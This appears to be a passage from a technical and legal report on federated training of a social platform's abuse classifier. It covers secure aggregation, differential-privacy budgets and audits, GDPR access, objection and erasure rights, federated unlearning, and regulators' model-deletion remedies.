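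The platform should repeat the tests when it changes the model or the minimum number of clients, when researchers publish a stronger attack, and after any security incident that exposes data an attacker could combine with the updates.

Single updates will most likely fail the test unless the platform adds protection. Updates that fail are personal data, so the platform needs a legal basis for handling them, a deletion date and an honest privacy notice, but the failure does not make the training unlawful. If the finished classifier fails, it is also personal data, which affects what the platform must do when someone objects or asks for erasure.

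Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it. If the platform attacks 1,000 test clients and recovers nothing, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate just under that limit, an attacker could still recover posts from about three people in a round with 1,000 clients. More trials would lower the limit, and a theoretical argument for why the attack cannot work would lower it further, but the invented posts may lack whatever makes a real person's posts stand out.

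Passing a test also shows resistance only to the attacks that the platform tried, as the EDPB states in paragraph 55 of Opinion 28/2024. Suppose that in 2023 a platform trained GPT-2 on eight film-review sentences at a time and tested its updates with LAMP, then a leading attack on text. The recovered text would have scored about 7 out of 100, and the platform might have concluded that its updates were safe. A year later, Petrov and colleagues' attack scored 100 on the same task. Under the EDPB's draft, anonymous data become personal data again when identification becomes likely, and the controller is accountable for what it does with them from then on.

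## Adding secure aggregation and differential privacy

A platform whose model updates fail these tests can add two protections. Secure aggregation prevents the aggregator from seeing any single client's update. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one client from the sum of the updates or from the finished classifier. A platform that wants to protect volunteers from its own staff as well as from outsiders needs both.

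### Three phones whose masks cancel

In the earlier example, Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's phones changed the "clown" parameter by +0.30, −0.10 and +0.05. Multiplying each change by the number of posts on that phone (100, 300 and 600) gives 30, −30 and 30. The aggregator needs only the sum of these, 30, and the total number of posts, 1,000, to calculate the average change of +0.03.

Google researchers published the first practical protocol for secure aggregation, SecAgg, in 2017. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its value and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as a clock does at 12. With a limit of 1,000, Ben's −30 becomes 970.

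| Phone | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | + 417 (shared with Ben) + 852 (shared with Chloe) | 299 |
| Ben | 970 | − 417 (shared with Ana) + 268 (shared with Chloe) | 821 |
| Chloe | 30 | − 852 (shared with Ana) − 268 (shared with Ben) | 910 |

The three values add up to 2,030, which wraps around to 30, the correct sum. Because of the wrapping, Ana's phone was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 999 whatever her true value was, so the aggregator can learn nothing about her from 299. The phones can mask their post counts in the same way, so that the aggregator learns that they hold 1,000 posts in total but not that Ana holds 100.

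A real update contains millions of numbers, so each pair of phones agrees on a short secret and expands it into a mask as long as the model (*DisAgg*, 2026).

The protocol also has to handle phones that go offline. If Chloe's phone disconnects before sending anything, the other two values add up to 120 after wrapping around, although Ana's and Ben's true values add up to zero. The 120 is left over from Chloe's masks. To remove it, each phone gives the others pieces of its secrets at the start, and the phones still online send the server enough pieces to rebuild Chloe's masks.

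*Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) describes a risk that this repair creates. A malicious server could declare that Chloe had dropped out, collect the pieces, and then remove the masks from her update when it arrived. Each phone therefore adds a second, private mask. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), the other phones help the server remove either the shared masks of a phone that dropped out or the private mask of one that stayed. As long as enough phones follow the rules, the server never gets both for the same phone.

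Secure aggregation is slow when many phones take part. Three phones form three pairs, but 1,000 phones form 499,500, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks of missing phones as a major bottleneck. SecAgg+, a later version of the original protocol, reduces the work by pairing each phone with only some of the others.

### What a masked sum still gives away

Secure aggregation protects Ana only if enough honest clients take part in the round with her, since Ben and Chloe could together recover her value by subtracting their own from the sum. The app should therefore not send an update if a round has fewer than a minimum number of clients.

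A dishonest server can get around the minimum by filling a round with clients it controls. The server also relays the messages in which phones agree on their masks, so it could impersonate other phones unless each phone can check whose keys it has received. The platform also writes the app and could publish a version that leaks the masks. Users could in principle inspect the app, but only "with substantial effort", according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's systems. An independent review of each version of the app would be more realistic.

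These weaknesses affect the legal argument that masked updates are not personal data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation note that encryption is reversible by design, so a controller has to assess whether anyone with access to the data could decrypt them. The same reasoning should apply to masks. A platform that could unmask updates by changing its own app would struggle to show that the updates are anonymous in its hands, but could fairly claim that masking makes misuse much harder.

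Masking also hides poisoned updates from the aggregator, as *SAFELearning* (2021) points out. The platform can check the shared model against its central test set after each round and reject the round if performance collapses, but it cannot tell which phone was responsible.

Even when everyone follows the protocol, secure aggregation produces the same sum that an ordinary server would have calculated, so it does not reduce what the sum or the trained classifier can reveal.

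### Epsilon, delta, clipping and noise

Differential privacy compares two versions of the same training process, one with Ana's phone and one without it. For every possible set of results, it requires that

P(result with Ana) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Ana) + δ

and that the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any result can become because Ana took part. At an epsilon of 1, no result can become more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance delta (δ). Smaller values of both give stronger protection.

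Training meets this definition by clipping each client's update and adding noise. Clipping limits the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, the update (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the limit, called the clip norm, is 1, Ana's phone shrinks that update to (0.6, 0.8), so she can move the sum by at most 1 in any direction. Training then adds random noise to every number in the sum, with a standard deviation equal to the clip norm times a "noise multiplier". A higher multiplier hides Ana's contribution better.

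How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on how many clients' updates are averaged. With 25 clients and a noise multiplier of 0.875, the noise in the average update has a standard deviation of 3.5% of the clip norm. With 6,500 clients and a multiplier of 7, it is 0.1%, even though the noise added to the sum is eight times as large.

### Who adds the noise, and who must be trusted

The guarantee protects Ana only against people who see results after the noise has gone in, so it matters who adds it.

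| | A trusted server adds it | Each phone adds enough for itself | The phones add it jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the aggregator sees | Every client's update | Every client's update, with heavy noise | Only the sum, with noise |
| Whom Ana must trust | The platform, to add the noise and not look at or keep her update | The software on her own phone | Her own phone's software, the masking protocol, and enough other phones to add their share |
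| Noise in the sum of 1,000 updates | 1 unit | About 32 units | 1 unit |

These arrangements are known as central, local and distributed differential privacy. The figure is about 32, the square root of 1,000, because independent noise from different phones partly cancels. The ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, says in its guidance *Differential privacy* that the local version needs many more users to produce useful results and often uses a higher epsilon in practice.

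In the distributed version, each phone adds about one thirty-second of the noise that the sum needs and then masks its update. Its own noise would be too little to protect that update, but the aggregator sees only the total. If a fifth of the phones left out their noise, the standard deviation of the total noise would fall by about 11%, so the designers have to build in a margin.

In an intermediate arrangement, phones mask their updates and the server adds noise to the exact sum. Users must trust the server with that sum but not with their individual updates. Google used this arrangement for two of the keyboard models described in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper assumes an "honest-but-curious" server and reports that training was notably slower with secure aggregation.

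### From epsilon to the odds of being caught

An epsilon means little to a volunteer or a judge, but it can be converted into a limit on membership inference, the attack that tells whether a given client took part. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the formula:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The true-positive rate is the share of participants whom the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-participants whom the attacker wrongly identifies as participants. If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and delta is 0.001, then at an epsilon of 3 the true-positive rate is at most 20.1 × 0.1% + 0.1%, or about 2%. The table lists these limits beside the accuracy that Leonidou and colleagues measured in their experiments with noise, which used 628 simulated clients, 100 rounds and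 the same delta.

| Epsilon | Most participants an attacker can identify | Out of 628 clients | AUC of the abuse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 3 | 20% below the result without noise |
| 3 | 2% | 13 | About 0.75 |
| 5 | 15% | 94 | About 0.80 |
| No noise | No limit | 628 | 0.85 |

At an epsilon of 10, the formula gives more than 2,000%, which sets no limit. Against a more cautious attacker, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the limit would be about 22%.

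The percentages are upper limits on what the best possible attack could achieve, and real attacks usually achieve much less. A platform that chose an epsilon of 5 could prove only that no more than 15% of its volunteers would be exposed.

### How far the noise experiments can be relied on

Below an epsilon of 1.5, training became unstable, and four of ten runs ended with an AUC between 0.10 and 0.30, far worse than guessing. Training with noise also took about 100 rounds to level off, while the classifier without noise reached an acceptable AUC after 20 to 30. At an epsilon of 5, the 0.05 drop in AUC adds to the existing gap between federated and central training.

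The delta of 0.001 is weak for 628 people. A system that published each client's entire dataset with a probability of 0.001, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy it, but would expose at least one client in 47% of training runs. Leonidou and colleagues' random noise does not fail in this all-or-nothing way, but a delta of that size does not rule out such a failure. They say they set delta to one divided by the total number of samples, which would be 0.000016 for their clients' 62,800 tweets.

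The epsilon values also assume that an attacker doesn't know which clients took part in each round. The simulation picked clients at random, 66 per round on average at an epsilon of 5, so a typical client joined about ten of the 100 rounds. If an attacker knew which ten, the same noise would give an epsilon of about 15. Xu and colleagues explain that an operator has limited control over sampling on real phones. A platform that copied the simulated settings onto real phones therefore could not claim the same epsilon. Google switched to a method called DP-FTRL, which links the noise across rounds and does not need random sampling.

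Because the server in this design sees each update before adding noise, epsilon limits what other clients and outsiders could learn but not what the platform could learn. Secure aggregation would fill much of this gap, but Leonidou and colleagues did not test it.

Noise is a particular problem for moderation because it hides patterns found on only a few clients. If a new slur has reached three phones, their combined clipped updates can move the sum by at most three times the clip norm. With a noise multiplier of 7, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of seven times the clip norm, which would hide the slur's effect in that round. According to the ICO's guidance, differential privacy is better suited to finding broad trends than to detecting anomalies or detailed patterns. A classifier trained this way would probably learn common insults well but be slow to learn those aimed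 at a small minority.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

Google's guarantees for its keyboard models, like those in the experiments on tweets, apply to one client. They limit how much the trained model can differ depending on whether Ana's phone is included in training. For a keyboard, that is nearly the same as protecting Ana, because the phone holds what she typed. However, someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two clients.

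On a social platform, however, many phones can hold posts about the same person. If 40 volunteers' phones hold posts about Marta, removing one from the training leaves 39 that still do. The standard rule for groups multiplies epsilon by the number of clients, so an epsilon of 3 for each phone becomes 120 for Marta, which provides no meaningful limit. The same applies to Ana's own posts when they appear in other people's feeds. The classifier may still reveal nothing about either of them, but the stated epsilon is no evidence of that.

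This matters under the EDPB's draft guidelines. Their with-and-without test for inferences is close to the definition of differential privacy, but it removes "all data relating to" the person, which for Marta means removing her data from all 40 phones at once. A guarantee that covers one client at a time addresses this test for a volunteer who wrote everything on the phone, but not for the people in the volunteer's feed.

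Central training can also use differential privacy, and it can more easily give the guarantee per author. A server that holds the posts knows who wrote each one, so it can limit how much each author contributes to the whole training set. Phones cannot easily coordinate such a limit without telling the platform whose posts they hold. Neither design can reliably count the posts that mention Marta, and removing names before training would help her more than adding noise would.

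### The budgets that Google reports

Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented system that trains on phones with differential privacy. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Gboard's first model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish next-word prediction, went into use in February 2022. Google now requires differential privacy for all new Gboard language models trained this way. Google had previously trained some models with clipping and noise and tested them for memorisation, but without a formal guarantee.

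Google mostly states its budgets in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which has a single parameter, rho (ρ). A value of rho corresponds to a different epsilon for every delta, and a standard formula converts between them:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

This shows why a regulator can learn little from an epsilon quoted without its delta. Xu and colleagues report epsilons from 5.13 to 9.56, at a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, for seven models that help to rank suggested words. Taken alone, an epsilon of 9.01 gives no useful limit on the attacker, since e^9.01 times 0.1% is far above 100%. But the same model has a rho of 0.89, for which the formula gives an epsilon of about 4.3 at a delta of 0.04. This limits the attacker to about 11% of participants. The table applies the same conversion to five other budgets, using the most favourable delta for each model.

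| Gboard model | Rho | Most participants an attacker can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2022 | 0.81 | 9.5% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 1.86 | 40% |
| US English with secure aggregation, 2023 | 0.25 | 1.7% |
| English production model before the 2026 test | 0.641 | 6.5% |
| English model from the 2026 system | 0.215 | 1.5% |

The model with the fewest users, about 830,000 by Google's estimate, has the weakest privacy guarantee. Each round used 6,500 phones, so in a smaller population the same phones have to take part more often, and each time uses up more of the privacy budget. In the 2023 models, no phone took part more than eight times.

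The example platform has a million users, 46,000 of whom volunteered in the earlier illustration of opt-in rates. With 6,500 phones per round, each volunteer's phone would have to take part about every seventh round, or some 140 times in 1,000 rounds. The platform could use fewer phones per round, but the noise would then distort the average more. Starting from a model pretrained on public text would help, and saved Google about 1,000 rounds on one model. Better noise methods also help, and *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports gains from one on four production tasks. Even so, a platform of this size should not expect to match Google's figures.

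### The newest system uploads the data

The best figure in the table comes from a system that Daly and colleagues describe, which gives up federated learning's best-known feature, calculating updates on users' phones. Instead, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google's servers, where only a trusted execution environment can decrypt it. This is a sealed area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running and that keeps its memory hidden from the server's operator.

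Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. The key service releases decryption keys only to those programs and stops after a set time, such as 30 days, although Google describes the time limit as "best-effort". The training program runs and adds the noise inside the sealed area, and anyone can read its code in the log to check how it adds the noise.

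The uploads let the program space out its uses of each phone's data as far as possible. In one comparison, that reduced a phone's participation from eight rounds to three. A Japanese model learned from 17.8 million uploads, compared with 8.5 million phones under the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new English model matched the production model on the main typing measures. It used a third of the privacy budget and trained in three weeks instead of two months.

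This design would solve some practical problems for a moderation classifier. A program with access to all the uploads could remove 400 copies of the same joke, which separate phones cannot do. It could also train larger models, although Google has not yet gone beyond 10 million parameters.

Legally, though, it brings the system closer to central training. A platform that used it could not tell users that their data stay on their phones, or rely on arguments that assume they do. Other people's posts and messages would sit on its servers in encrypted form, and the platform would be the controller of that storage and of everything the approved program did. If the servers were outside the EU, the transfer rules would be harder to avoid. Daly and colleagues still call the system federated learning, under a definition Google proposed in 2024 that depends on users' control over their data rather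 than on where the computation happens.

Users must also trust the sealed area and the company that made the chip. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known limitations, including attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as memory access. A platform would need to assess those limitations in its DPIA. But it could also give an authority a public record of which code was allowed to access the data, which the older designs lack.

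### Checking that the guarantee is real

Differential privacy's guarantees hold only if the software implements the mathematics correctly, and often it does not. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries for it, including the widely used Opacus and Diffprivlib, and found 13 violations of the guarantees. Their tool runs the same code on two datasets that differ by one person, with identical random numbers, and looks for differences where none should appear. Typical faults include underestimating how much one person can change a result and letting private data influence steps that should not depend on it. A platform could run such tests whenever its engineers change the training code.

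The other method is a membership inference test with planted records, like the one in the test plan. The formula for the odds can then be used to calculate a minimum epsilon from the attack's results. If an attack identifies 2% of participants at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a negligible delta, the true epsilon must be at least about 3. That would disprove a claimed epsilon of 1.5. It would be consistent with a claim of 5 but would not confirm it, because a better attack might raise the minimum.

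*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that many published audits made a statistical mistake with the threshold the attack uses to decide who took part. Auditors often tried several thresholds, reported the highest epsilon, and calculated their confidence as if they had chosen the threshold in advance. Without a correction, the results exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave figures 5% to 93% lower.

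The platform should choose the threshold on one set of models and measure on another, because using the same set for both could lead an authority to accuse a compliant platform of breaking its promise. The platform should also give the authority the proof and the code review with the result.

### What regulators accept

EU and UK regulators favour secure aggregation and differential privacy, but neither the EDPB's opinion on AI models nor the UK guidance specifies how low epsilon must be. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB tells authorities to check, "crucially", whether a developer used appropriate and effective privacy-preserving techniques, and gives differential privacy as its example. The opinion does not make differential privacy compulsory or treat it as sufficient. The EDPB also asks for metrics on the likelihood of re-identification, and a table of epsilon, delta and the corresponding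 odds would be a good way to provide these.

The ICO's guidance says that differential privacy "does not necessarily result in anonymous information" and that organisations should tune it case by case, considering how sensitive the data are, how many people they cover and how often the organisation will release results. The ICO's post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit says that an appropriate amount of noise can anonymise the output of federated learning, but that organisations should not assume adding noise will do so. The guidance is under review following the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act.

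For moderation, the ICO's most important point is that privacy losses add up when the same people's data go into repeated releases. In its example, ten queries a year at an epsilon of 0.1 each add up to an epsilon of 1 after one year and 5 after five. A platform that retrained its abuse classifier every month with the same volunteers, at Google's best rho of 0.215, would reach a total rho of 2.58 in a year. That is a weaker privacy guarantee than any Gboard model in the table has.

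The platform therefore needs to set a privacy budget for the whole life of the classifier, not for each version. It could make the budget last longer by using different volunteers each month or by retraining less often, though less frequent retraining would give abusers longer to use new slang before the classifier learned it. Its DPIA should record the budget, the delta, whether the guarantee covers a post, a phone or a person, and who sees the updates before noise is added. An authority would need these details to judge whether an epsilon of 3 protected anyone.

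## Answering objections, erasure requests and unlawful training

Some people will want their data removed from a platform's classifier, however well the platform protects it. Suppose Ana has volunteered her phone for training and also writes public posts. She sends the platform one message asking what data of hers it has used, objecting to any further training on that data, and requesting its erasure. The platform has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

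Ana's rights depend partly on the legal basis. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* lists access and erasure as general rights, but the right to object applies only where the controller relies on legitimate interest or public interest. Ana can therefore withdraw her consent to training on her phone, and object to the use of her public posts wherever the training happens. Neither step stops the finished classifier from scoring her posts, because scoring is separate processing.

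### Finding Ana's data

Article 15 entitles Ana to a copy of her data and to details such as the purpose, the recipients and the storage period. With central training, the platform can search the training copy for her posts. If she writes two posts a day and the platform picks 86,000 at random from a year's 730 million, the chance that the set contains any of hers is only about 8%. Most people who ask will learn that the platform used none of their posts. If it did use Ana's, she should also receive their labels.

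With federated training, the platform can combine its record of the rounds Ana joined with the app's list of the posts her phone used. Unless the platform logs which phones used which posts, it can't tell her whether other volunteers' phones trained on posts she wrote, only that they may have.

The platform might try to rely on Article 11. It provides that a controller whose purposes do not require it to identify people need not keep or collect extra information solely to comply with the GDPR. If the controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person asking, it must tell them so where possible. Articles 15 to 20 then no longer apply, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

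This argument usually fails for a central training copy, which the platform can match to the original posts. It is stronger for a sum of updates under secure aggregation, because the platform never sees Ana's contribution. Ana could supply the missing information if her phone had kept copies of its updates. Marta, who has no account, could send links to the posts that mention her, and the platform would then have to deal with those posts.

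Article 11 suspends some rights, but not the right to object under Article 21. Article 12(2) allows a controller to refuse an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, but the platform knows Ana's account and can exclude its posts from future training.

### Stopping future training

To object under Article 21, Ana must give reasons relating to her particular situation, such as months of harassment. The platform must then stop using her posts unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. It will rarely have such grounds for one author, whose posts it can easily replace. It might have them if 200 people who had organised a harassment campaign all objected, since their posts could be its only examples of a new kind of abuse. While the platform considers an objection, Article 18 lets Ana demand that it restrict its use of her posts, which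 in practice means leaving them out of training.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 suggests safeguards that go further than these rights, such as a reasonable delay between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people have time to act, and erasure even where Article 17 does not require it. An opt-out that requires no reasons is simpler to run than objections under Article 21, but the platform would have to honour it for the 200 harassers too.

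An objection works best before training begins. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes in its account of the Cologne ruling that Meta gave users an effective right to object before it started training. LinkedIn warned users on its FAQ page that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

The table shows what the platform can do when Ana's request arrives at different stages.

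| Stage | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delete her posts from the training copy | Stop selecting her phone, and mark her posts so that no other phone trains on them |
| Between rounds, or partway through central training | Delete her posts and go back to a version of the model saved before it read them | Apply the same measures from the next round, and delete the training database on her phone |
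| After the model is finished | Train a new version without her posts | Train a new version on the phones that are still available |

Marking each post is better than sending every phone a list of people who have objected, because strangers would learn from the list that Ana had objected. The app should check for the mark just before each training round.

### Why deleting a post does not undo its effect

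Deleting Ana's data stops its future use but does not change the trained model. In the earlier example, her phone helped raise the "clown" parameter from 0.50 to 0.53 in one round. Without her, the average from Ben's and Chloe's phones would have been exactly 0.50.

The platform can remove Ana's effect by subtracting the 0.03 she added only if no further training has taken place. Suppose each phone moves the parameter halfway towards the value that its own posts favour, which is 0.30 for Ben and 0.60 for Chloe. If Ana leaves after the first round, their phones start the second from 0.53 and send back 0.415 and 0.565, which gives a new weighted average of 0.515. Subtracting 0.03 gives 0.485, which is too low because the second round had already undone half of Ana's effect. The correct value is still 0.50, but to find it the platform would have to run the training on Ben's and Chloe's phones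 again without her contribution.

In this example, Ana's effect would halve every round by itself, but real models do not reliably lose a person's influence this way. If the embedding layer is trainable and a local nickname appears only on Ana's phone, training on other phones will not reverse the change to that word's row, so the traces that last longest may be the ones that identify someone.

### Removing someone from a finished classifier

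According to The National Law Review, the French authority considers that people's rights cover models as well as training datasets, unless the model is anonymous, and it calls for realistic and proportionate solutions. If the classifier is not anonymous, the platform can retrain it in full or use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to resemble one trained without the data.

Full retraining is the cleanest method, and for a small central classifier it takes little compute. The platform deletes Ana's posts from the saved training set and reruns the same code. To reduce the compute further, it can divide the set by author into ten parts, train a model on each and average their scores. Removing Ana then means retraining only one model. Each model would learn from about 8,600 posts, which may be enough, since Leonidou and colleagues' central classifier hardly improved between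 5,000 and 50,000 tweets.

A platform need not retrain for every erasure request. PPC Land reports that the French authority accepts periodic retraining, which limits costs and deals with several requests at once. The platform has to retrain its moderation classifier anyway as slang changes. But each new version must start from a model that was never trained on Ana's data. If the platform saves time by continuing to train last month's classifier, her data will still influence the new version.

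Handling requests in batches also protects the people who make them. Anyone with the versions of a classifier from before and after data are removed can compare them, and if only one person's data were removed, the comparison may reveal what those data were.

*CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a commentary on the same guidance, describes filters as the other way to answer requests. It discusses them mainly for generative AI, where a filter can keep a name out of the output. An abuse classifier could replace Ana's username with a neutral word before scoring a post, so the name no longer raised the score. That would prevent one harm but leave her data in the parameters, including the copies on volunteers' phones.

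In a coordinated check on the right to erasure, 764 controllers answered questions from national authorities. The EDPB (2026) reports that some of them responded to erasure requests by anonymising the data ineffectively instead of deleting it. An example would be removing Ana's username from the training copy but keeping her posts.

### Unlearning in a federated system

Full retraining is much harder with federated training, because the platform cannot rerun the original process. Some volunteers have left, and well-designed phones have deleted the old posts. The platform can only train a new model on whatever the remaining phones hold now, which uses their batteries again. Training can also be slow. Google's older system took two months to train its English keyboard model.

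This is why researchers have developed federated unlearning. *EFU* (2025) divides the methods into passive ones, where the server estimates the correction from stored updates, and active ones, where clients take part in new training to undo the data's effect.

Passive methods conflict with two safeguards a platform would want. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing Ana's individual updates, and keeping every client's updates in case someone leaves would create a large store of what is almost certainly personal data. Active methods don't need that store, but they need phones to stay online and sometimes need help from the person who wants to leave.

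*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) reports unlearning two to three times faster than retraining. The method keeps only the most important past updates and adjusts each layer of the model separately. If that speed-up applied to a two-month training run, removal would still take roughly three to four weeks, about as long as the platform normally has to answer Ana. Goswami tested the method on images, handwritten characters and medical data, so the figure may not hold for a text classifier.

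### Whether anyone can check the removal

Ana cannot tell from an email saying "we have removed your data" whether the platform has removed it. In *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue that clients have no reliable way to verify removal, and that current metrics and simple notifications give too little assurance. They propose a framework for building verification into the unlearning process.

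Cryptography can solve part of the problem. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives departing devices a way to check the server's result against a kind of digital fingerprint, and proves that a server has a negligible chance of passing off a forged result. The check shows that the server did the prescribed calculation, but not that the calculation removed all of the device's influence. A server that subtracted 0.03 from the "clown" parameter after the second round, as prescribed, could pass such a check and still have the wrong value.

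Other methods try to limit how much the data still influences the model. According to the survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026), a certificate of removal can be a statistical bound on how far the corrected model differs from one that never used the data. One method in the survey, for recommendation systems, rolls back a client's past updates in the most significant rounds and estimates the error this leaves. Such a bound does not cover Ana's posts that were used in training on other people's phones, and neither does differential privacy for one client at a time.

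*EFU* instead hides the request from the server, so that a dishonest operator cannot single out people who want to leave. But this fits awkwardly with the GDPR, because Ana addresses her request to the controller, which must be able to prove that it complied.

A more practical check is for the platform to test its own erasure procedure. It could plant invented posts through test accounts, send itself erasure requests for some of them, and run a membership inference attack before and after the removal. If the attack still flags the erased posts as training data more often than posts that were never in the training set, the procedure has failed. The results would give an authority better evidence than a promise, and volunteers could read them too.

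### A classifier trained without a valid legal basis

In Ana's example, we assumed that the training was lawful. Suppose instead that the platform trained its classifier on users' phones, using direct messages that nobody had reported or agreed to share, and later sold the classifier to a company that runs online forums.

Under Article 17(1)(d), people can demand the erasure of unlawfully processed data, and authorities can order it without waiting for a request. The measures in Opinion 28/2024 include a fine, a temporary limit on processing and the erasure of the part of the dataset that the controller used unlawfully. Where partial erasure is not possible, an authority can order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. The authority can consider the gravity of the breach, the cost, and whether retraining would fix the problem.

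Federated training gives an authority fewer measures milder than deleting the classifier. There is no central dataset to erase in part, and the messages on users' phones belong in their conversations. Only the stored updates and the classifier are left to delete, so an order to delete the classifier becomes easier to justify.

The opinion then considers what happens to the model after unlawful training, depending on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

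**The platform keeps the classifier.** If the model is not anonymous, authorities decide case by case whether training and use are separate purposes and how far the original breach affects later use. A platform that relies on legitimate interest to use the classifier must count the unlawful training against itself in the balancing test. That would weigh heavily here because people do not expect software to learn from their private messages. An order to delete the unlawfully processed data would also stop the platform from using it.

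**The forum company buys the classifier with personal data still inside it.** Both companies must be able to show that their own processing is lawful. The EDPB expects a buyer to make an appropriate assessment of where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach, in more depth where the risks are greater. A federated classifier comes with no training set to inspect, so the buyer should ask for the consent screens, the DPIA, the record of training tasks sent to phones and the leak tests. If the seller cannot produce them, the buyer would find it hard to claim later that it had checked. If the platform has to erase the data, Article 19 may also require it to notify the buyer.

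If the platform anonymises the classifier before selling it, and can demonstrate that operating the model involves no personal data from training, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation and that the earlier breach should not affect it. The forum company still needs a legal basis for scoring its own users' posts, but the platform's breach does not undermine that basis.

This seems to give developers an incentive to train unlawfully, anonymise the model and sell it. The opinion limits that incentive because developers must do more than assert anonymity, and authorities can still take corrective measures against the original training. National law can be stricter. The opinion cites an Italian rule that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data-protection law. The platform's harder task would be proving anonymity, because thousands of phones received versions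 of the model during training, before any final clean-up.

### Stopping training and deleting models in practice

In the best-known European case, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the High Court in August 2024 to act against X, which was training its Grok AI models on the public posts of EU users. It was the first time the regulator had used its urgent power to seek an order suspending, restricting or prohibiting processing (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The judge remarked that X had introduced some protective measures only months after the processing began. The case ended with a promise from X about the data.

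X denied any breach and called the orders sought "draconian". According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), it then gave a permanent undertaking to delete, and not to process, the posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and its lawyer said it had already deleted them. Neither account mentions deleting any model trained on them. On the day the case ended, the Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for the opinion that became Opinion 28/2024. It has since opened an inquiry into whether using the posts to train Grok was lawful.

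The authority has mostly relied on negotiation. After it raised concerns about LinkedIn's plans to train generative models, the company reduced the data it would use, added filters for sensitive content and improved its notices. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) says that users can object through a settings switch or a form. It also says that the authority has not approved the training or found it compliant, and that LinkedIn must report on its safeguards within five months of starting.

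Its position on private messages is much firmer. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private communications gathered through AI agents. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and says it does not comply with the GDPR. The statement does not discuss federated learning, and a court might accept exceptions, for example where everyone in a conversation has agreed. Even so, training on unreported direct messages would now go against the stated view of the authority that supervises many of the largest technology companies in Europe.

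The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and required companies to delete models. It acted under a ban on deceptive business practices, so its power in these cases depends on what a company told its users. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the Cambridge Analytica case, in which the FTC ordered the deletion of any algorithms derived even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

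The next case concerned Everalbum, a photo app that had allegedly misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC required it to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' uploads. Mintz reports that the company had 90 days to delete the models and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so.

In March 2026, the FTC announced a milder settlement over its allegation that the dating site OkCupid had given another company, Clarifai, access to nearly three million users' photos, contrary to OkCupid's privacy policy. The settlement bans OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but the FTC's summary of the terms includes no deletion of data or models. Clarifai said in April that it had deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them, as Reuters'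 *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing.

Orders to delete models may become rarer in the United States. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador describing the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

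## Using the classifier to make decisions about users

A platform that trained its classifier lawfully and honours every erasure request can still break the law when it uses the classifier on people. Scoring a user's post and hiding it is new processing of that user's data, with its own purpose, legal basis and risks. This is true whether the classifier was trained on a server or on other people's phones. The user may even be worse off if federated training or added noise made the classifier less accurate.

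### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition, so a platform can breach it even if the user never objects.

The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by an EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the platform must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

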